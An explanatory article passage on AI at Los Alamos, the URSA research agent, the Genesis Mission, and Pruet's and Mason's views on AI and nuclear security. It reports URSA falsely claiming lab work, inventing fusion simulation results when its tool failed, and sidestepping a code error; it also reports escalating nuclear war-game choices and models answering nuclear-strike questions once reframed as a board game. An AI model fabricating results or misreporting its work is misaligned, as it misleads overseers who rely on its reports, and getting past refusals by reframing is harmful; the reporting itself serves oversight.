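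The comparison has limits. URSA had read a relevant paper and its language model had learned some fusion physics in training, while the statistical method started with neither. URSA is meant to use that knowledge, but a human specialist has it too, and the researchers did not compare URSA with one. They report only three runs of URSA on this problem. Helios also simulates the capsule in one dimension, so it leaves out the uneven compression that can ruin a real experiment.

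Grosskopf and colleagues are unusually frank about URSA's failures. When they asked it to find alloys for use at very low temperatures, it claimed to have made samples and tested them in a laboratory. It kept claiming this even after they repeatedly told it that it couldn't do such work. Another time, when the link to Helios was broken, URSA noted the fault and then made up the results, including a believable curve of improving designs and a final best design. In a third case, instead of correcting an error in its code, it installed an older version of a common software package, which caused further problems.

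The invented fusion results are the most worrying. Someone who read only the final summary would have had no reason to doubt it, and every later calculation based on it would have been wrong. The researchers recommend that people review the files at each stage and that the system keep a record of its actions independent of the language model's own account. This advice matters even more for classified work, where fewer people could notice a mistake. The independent record is still worth having even though models have improved a great deal since 2025 and may invent results less often, because a better model can also write a more convincing false report.

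### Mission, Vision and the Genesis Mission

Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several civilian research projects that were still running. In response, the laboratory plans two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for open science. HPE will build both on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, which are two generations newer than Venado's, according to NNSA (2026).

The civilian researchers will have a long wait for the laboratory's next machine for basic science. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install it in 2026, and Vox reported that both computers would debut that summer. But in July 2026 NNSA said it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028, and it promised only a first Vera Rubin server, for testing, in the summer of 2026. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said the machines would help cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes".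 They may speed up some calculations that much, but most discoveries also require other work.

The new machines should also support the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. Mason told the town hall that its aim is a closed loop, in which AI helps scientists form hypotheses and then test them with simulations and the laboratories' instruments. The target is to double the productivity of the department's research within five years and of the country's within ten. The United States spends about 3.5% of its gross domestic product on research, and Mason said the programme should make that as productive as spending 7%. Scientific productivity has no agreed measure, so it will be hard to tell whether the programme has succeeded.

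Los Alamos and Sandia will together lead 13 Genesis projects, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026). Horwath puts the whole programme at $5 billion, compared with the $320 million that Vox gave for the initiative announced in late 2025. Some of the growth may come at the expense of other science, though Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the programme, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis in an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

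### Objections to the expansion

Federal officials recently adopted a plan to expand Los Alamos that includes another supercomputing complex. Critics told Vox that the plan fails to account for the electricity and water the site will use, or for the hazardous waste from making pits. Grider said he had never expected to spend so much of his time thinking about power and water. Mason has acknowledged that the laboratory was running short of electricity and called an upgrade of its supply essential for future computing and AI. The upgrade includes a new power line from Santa Fe, which he said had drawn much public discussion. In 2025, some residents of Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, also opposed a data centre that Los Alamos and the University of Michigan planned to build there.

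Scientists at the laboratory reply that AI may lead to cleaner and more plentiful energy, for example by helping to design heat-resistant materials for fusion reactors. They may be right, but this does not answer the objection, because the computers need power and water now and commercial fusion may be decades away. A community near a new data centre could bear the burden without ever benefiting. The critics have good reason to ask for a fuller account of the environmental effects before construction.

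Officials also point to civilian work such as cancer treatment when people object that the laboratory mainly makes weapons. The laboratory does do this work, but weapons take up most of its budget, and Venado has moved from civilian science to national security work. Bob Webster, then the deputy director for weapons, defended the weapons work directly, arguing that the country builds weapons to prevent something stupid from happening.

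Webster also dismissed fears about AI itself. "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," he told Vox, referring to the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. The publicly described uses of Venado support him, since they are all research and engineering tasks and none gives a model any part in deciding whether to launch a weapon. Geoff Fairchild, the AI office's deputy director, said he had no estimate of the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe and had never discussed the question with colleagues. It is odd that a leader of the office that sets AI strategy at a nuclear laboratory had never discussed it with them, even if most of the office's work concerns more immediate problems.

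A more ordinary danger is that a model makes a subtle mistake in weapons research and nobody catches it. Outsiders cannot check the work because the questions, data and answers are secret, and officials would not let Keating question the model on Venado. The public has to rely on internal checks, above all Los Alamos and Livermore's reviews of each other's work. Those reviews work best when the laboratories make different mistakes, but if scientists at both ask the same copy of o3 for help, they may make the same mistake. Nobody has said that the annual assessment of the stockpile relies on the model, but the red teams should know wherever the model has contributed to the evidence.

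Los Alamos could tell the public more without revealing secrets. It could publish how often the model on Venado gets unclassified physics problems wrong, which version is running, and what records users must keep of the model's contribution. The URSA paper is a good precedent because it describes in detail how the researchers' own system invented results.

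## What Pruet and Mason say about AI and national security, 2025 to 2026

Pruet and Mason have both argued in public that the government should adopt AI quickly. They agree that the government needs far more computing power and closer ties with AI companies. They differ more over rivalry with China. Pruet has said he is uneasy about treating AI as an arms race, while Mason thinks the best protection is to develop the technology first.

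### Pruet's case for public investment

Around 2020, Pruet saw AI as one more useful tool, according to Dickman, who interviewed him in March 2025. Large models changed his mind. In 2017, Google researchers had published the transformer, a neural network design that let developers build much bigger models, and the bigger models worked better. Pruet said that researchers had nearly run out of tests on which people still beat AI, and that nobody could predict what ten times as much computing would produce. He had come to see AI as a basic shift in how scientists make discoveries, and said this made him feel "like we're behind."

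Pruet's proposal draws on the example of Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research and then argued for permanent government support of science. After the war, physicists needed particle accelerators that no university could afford. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for them, and in return the laboratories got the universities' help. Pruet thinks the government should now do the same with computers for AI. A typical university might have 50 or 100 GPUs, he said, while Los Alamos was sharing Venado's far larger supply with researchers from the University of California, the University of Michigan and elsewhere.

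That example soon ended, when Venado moved to the classified network. A weapons laboratory will probably take back a shared computer whenever its own work becomes urgent, so a settlement like Bush's would need computers that the weapons programme cannot take.

Pruet also considered letting companies build the machines while everyone enjoyed the benefits. He warned that this could lead to "a very different country than the one we've been in". He didn't explain how, but one risk is that companies would decide which scientific problems get computing time and who sees the results. He still called partnership with industry the only possible path, because companies were so far ahead.

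Pruet thought AI was increasingly likely to give some countries a strategic and perhaps decisive advantage. China announced a national AI strategy within months of DeepMind's AlphaGo program beating the Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017. But Pruet was "increasingly uncomfortable" with the traditional arms-race view, because many people he respected thought AI posed enormous risks to humanity. He cited credible reports that China's leaders had reached the same conclusion. He said new international agreements might be the only way to manage the risks, but did not say what they should limit.

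### Pruet since joining OpenAI

At OpenAI, Pruet works with Josh Achiam, the company's chief futurist, who studies how AI will change the world. Achiam's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* describes their main interests as AI's unexpected effects on world events and the consequences of letting models think longer.

Pruet has also co-written two papers on security since leaving the AI office. In the first, Generous and colleagues argue that defence planners have relied on science advancing slowly enough for weapons to keep up. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Between 1994 and 2016, scientists raised their accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, they would not have matched DeepMind's AlphaFold model until the 2070s. A similar leap in finding submarines or breaking codes could defeat weapons that the United States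 has only begun to build.

One remedy Pruet and Mason propose is to prepare many different ways of striking back, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy. This could protect the deterrent against a single breakthrough, but a rival would probably see it as an arms build-up.

For the second paper, *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior security figures, including Mason and two of his deputies. The paper uses a case with two countries to explain when competition becomes dangerous. The country that leads in AI can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, while the country behind can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. The country behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it can expect to have time to respond, but it has a much stronger reason to strike first if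 AI might suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage.

Pruet and colleagues do not claim to know which case is closer to reality. They think the uncertainty is itself dangerous because governments put off expensive preparations while experts disagree.

Pruet's more recent *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum* (2026) describes an event on 17 June 2026 at which Mason and Budil spoke. He relays their argument that countries able to use AI at scale will benefit and that others may fall behind. He reports that a working group wanted governments and AI companies to share forecasts of where the technology is going. He does not return to international agreements, though that may only reflect the subject of the event.

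### Mason's testimony to Congress

Mason had made his own case for speed to a House subcommittee on 12 February 2025, before Pruet's interview appeared. In the written *Testimony of Dr. Thomas Mason* (2025), he said that American companies led the world in AI by months at best. He also said that China's government was spending more on AI than the US government and was probably ahead in adapting it to national security. He said Los Alamos was not working at the scale required, and he asked for a national initiative to apply the best American AI to security research.

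Mason expected AI to speed up weapons simulations, find new materials and shorten the path from design to production. Charlie McMillan, a former director, had come out of retirement to work on AI because he believed it could make some work 10 to 100 times faster. Mason argued that because scientific gains build on each other, the country that won the race to apply AI at scale "will not be caught".

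He had limited faith in export controls. He thought they might gain the United States some months but would also push rivals to develop their own technology, and that the months would be wasted unless American scientists used them to advance. In his oral statement to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (*From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs*, 2025), he told the members "We must get there first" and also asked for classified testbeds where the laboratories could assess new AI.

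### Who decides, and who advises

On 14 May 2026 Mason recorded a podcast, *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* (2026), for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). The host, Lindsay Shingler, quoted a newspaper report that leading AI models had used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated war games. Mason replied that the laboratories have no part in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He did not think decision-makers in any country were willing to delegate that choice to AI, and said Defense Department policy explicitly reserves it for people. He expects AI to be a very capable assistant that provides information while people exercise judgement.

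The war games are from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's move. The 95% is the share of games, not decisions, in which at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons for use on the battlefield. It may include games in which nobody fired, because threats of larger strikes rank above that level.

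All-out nuclear war happened in three games. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum. The games are weak evidence of how a real government would behave, because they had no human players for comparison and the countries and rules were artificial. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but that defence ministries are already exploring how AI could support human judgement in a crisis.

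A ban on delegation does not cover that kind of influence. The models in the study never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. If an AI assistant left such options out of a briefing, the president would still have full authority over the decision but would not see a possible way out.

Another problem is that a model may behave differently under time pressure. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadline. Still, an official who had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have greatly underestimated how likely it was to escalate that far.

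A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is not much protection either. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly, so researchers presented the decision to nine models as a move in a board game, and all nine took part.

Mason's prediction about delegation is plausible, but governments also need rules for advice from AI. Pruet and colleagues report that experts worry about AI shortening the time available for decisions. An official with only a few minutes may have little choice but to accept the AI's summary. Governments could test any advisory system under severe time pressure and require officials to draw up some options without AI.

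### Experiments and exam questions

Mason said in the podcast that AI models reproduce biases in their training data and sometimes make things up, though less often as they improve. He thinks weapons laboratories are well prepared for these errors because they have never simply trusted their simulations. They check that the computer solves a model correctly (verification) and that the results match experiments (validation).

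In OpenAI's recording of the June event, one of the two directors said that AI makes this checking more important. Scientists can understand how a conventional simulation reached its answer because it follows known physics, but they often cannot understand how an AI model reached its answer. Mason told Congress that experiments also supply data for training new models.

This method works well when someone can measure the result. If a model proposes a safer explosive, chemists can make a small amount and test it. The method works less well for a complete weapon, because the laboratory cannot test one at full scale. Mason also says the country has moved from preserving old weapons to designing new ones, such as the W93 warhead for submarines. The more a new design differs from those tested before 1992, the less the old test data can confirm about how it will perform.

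The method hardly works for advice in a nuclear crisis, because no experiment can show in advance whether a recommendation to attack or hold back is right. The main safeguard is therefore human judgement.

Mason worries about where that judgement will come from. In the podcast, he asked how people will become knowledgeable when ChatGPT can easily answer every question in a graduate entrance exam. At the June event, he said AI is very useful to people who know what they are doing, but physicists learn by working through problems and "humans are lazy". He has no solution, and thinks universities face some of the hardest problems.

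Los Alamos has the problem too, since more than half its staff have been there for less than five years, and Mason says newcomers need two or three years to get up to speed. A partial remedy would be to have new weapons designers solve some problems without AI before they rely on it. This would slow them down at first but help them recognise a bad answer later.

### Do small scientific leads compound?

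At the June event Mason called AI "just the natural extension of computing", which sounds more modest than Pruet's description of it as a basic shift. He still expects large consequences, because each breakthrough makes others easier. In the Cold War, he said, nuclear deterrence gave the United States and its allies time to pull further ahead each year in economic strength and technology, until the Soviet Union collapsed. AI could create a similar advantage that matters more after 20 years than after five.

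A country's lead compounds if it keeps improving faster than its rival. If two countries start level and one advances by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the ratio between them after *t* years is (1.03/1.02)^*t*. The faster country is 5% ahead after five years and about 22% ahead after 20.

This depends on AI continuing to give the leader faster growth, not just a head start. If both countries advance by 3% a year and one starts 1% ahead, it will still be only 1% ahead after 20 years.

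The calculation also assumes that knowledge doesn't spread. If the slower country also closed a tenth of the gap each year by copying, the lead after 20 years would be about 9% instead of 22%, and it would never grow much beyond 10%. Scientific papers, migration, spying and published models all help countries catch up. The Soviet Union had much less access to Western technology than China has now, so the Cold War is an imperfect guide.

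Mason's own testimony gives reasons to think that other countries could catch up with a winner. He told Congress that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had achieved impressive results with smaller computers. He also cited research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on 64 critical technologies. The United States led in 60 of them in 2003–2007 but in only seven by the time he testified, while China had gone from three to 57. The institute ranks countries by their research papers, not their weapons, but its figures show that a country can lose a very large scientific lead within two decades. Compounding is a good reason to invest steadily in research, but it does not make the first country to use AI at scale unbeatable.

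### Foreseeing what rivals can do

Mason gave a public lecture in San Diego on the day he recorded the podcast. According to IGCC (2026), he listed AI among the technologies that will shape security, but put nuclear weapons in a category of their own because the results of using them would certainly be horrific. When someone suggested that modernising the American arsenal might start a nuclear arms race, he pointed to China's expansion and said that a race was already under way, though he also asked, "If only one person is running, is it a race?"

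His remarks about AI in June were more direct. A country developing materials for a hypersonic missile used to leave clues in the research it pursued. If AI lets scientists skip many steps of that research, foreign analysts will have less to see. In OpenAI's recording, Mason said the only way he knew to avoid surprise was for the United States to push as hard as it could to use AI for its own purposes. A Los Alamos speaker, almost certainly Mason, then showed the laboratory's research agent URSA improving the design of an explosive charge. He said he would describe it as being for mining, given the setting.

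Generous and Pruet had made much the same argument in November 2025. Generous and colleagues write that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents might discover on a supercomputer, so the only way to find out is to try. They want the effort to be large because AI makes it so easy to try repeatedly. When an answer is easy to check, a country can accept thousands of failures if one attempt might succeed.

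This is a good argument for experimenting, but experiments at Los Alamos can only show what is possible, not what China is doing. Officials who assume that China has matched every American discovery may exaggerate the threat and respond to weapons that do not exist.

Pushing as hard as possible could also speed up the race. Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether Los Alamos is using AI to anticipate a weapon or to build one, and the same research can do both. They could use Mason's argument to justify a secret programme of their own. If they also believed Mason's claim that no one will catch up with the winner, they would be close to the most dangerous case that Pruet and colleagues describe, in which the country that is behind has an incentive to attack before it is too late.

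The international agreements Pruet suggests would address this danger but would be hard to enforce. During the Cold War, each side could count many of the other's missiles from space. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will allow major discoveries inside a data centre with few outward signs. If it does, neither government could easily check that the other was complying. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

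Mason is right that the United States cannot rely on watching its rivals. The laboratories should investigate specific dangers, such as whether AI could reveal where submarines are, which may take a great deal of computing. But finding out whether a weapon is possible does not require building it. Their findings could also help negotiators decide which activities are worth limiting and what evidence of cheating to look for.

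### Private technology and weapons work

Both men also worry that the government no longer controls the most important new technology. At the June event, one of the directors (probably Mason, because the remarks follow Budil's answer to the same question) called this the "inverse problem". After the Second World War, the government had to work out how companies could use nuclear energy, radar and other technologies it had developed. It took years to build the necessary institutions and rules, such as the National Science Foundation and export controls. Now companies have developed AI with their own money, and the government has less time to work out how to benefit from it.

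Mason's main answer is partnership with companies, which he told Congress would be a "win-win" because the government would get the leading models and companies could train them on the laboratories' scientific data. But the public paid for that data, and a company could make a lot of money from a model trained on it. To preserve the bargain that Pruet admired, the government could ask for something in return, such as cheap access for university researchers.

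Haynes has said little in public about AI policy, but he opened the June discussion by raising the "AI overhang", the gap between what AI can already do and what institutions do with it. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues in Achiam's newsletter that this gap could be destabilising, because if one country closes it quickly, the balance of power could shift faster than others have planned for.

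Budil thought the gap was widest in ordinary business systems. Mason was less concerned about those, because companies will sell the laboratory tools for finance, personnel and maintenance. He expected scientists to adopt AI as fast as the laboratory let them. He thought weapons work would be the hardest, partly because nuclear weapons have no commercial market, so companies have little reason to develop the right tools. Secrecy rules add delays. Budil said her laboratory buys smart machines and then removes the parts that communicate, which can leave staff unable to get the data out.

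The third obstacle is that the people who do the work are cautious, which Mason called appropriate. Budil agreed that there are good reasons for their caution, but she no longer wants to let weapons staff adopt AI at their own pace. Her impatience makes sense for tasks whose results people can check, such as searching old reports or drafting code, but less so for certifying a warhead, where a mistake could remain hidden for years.
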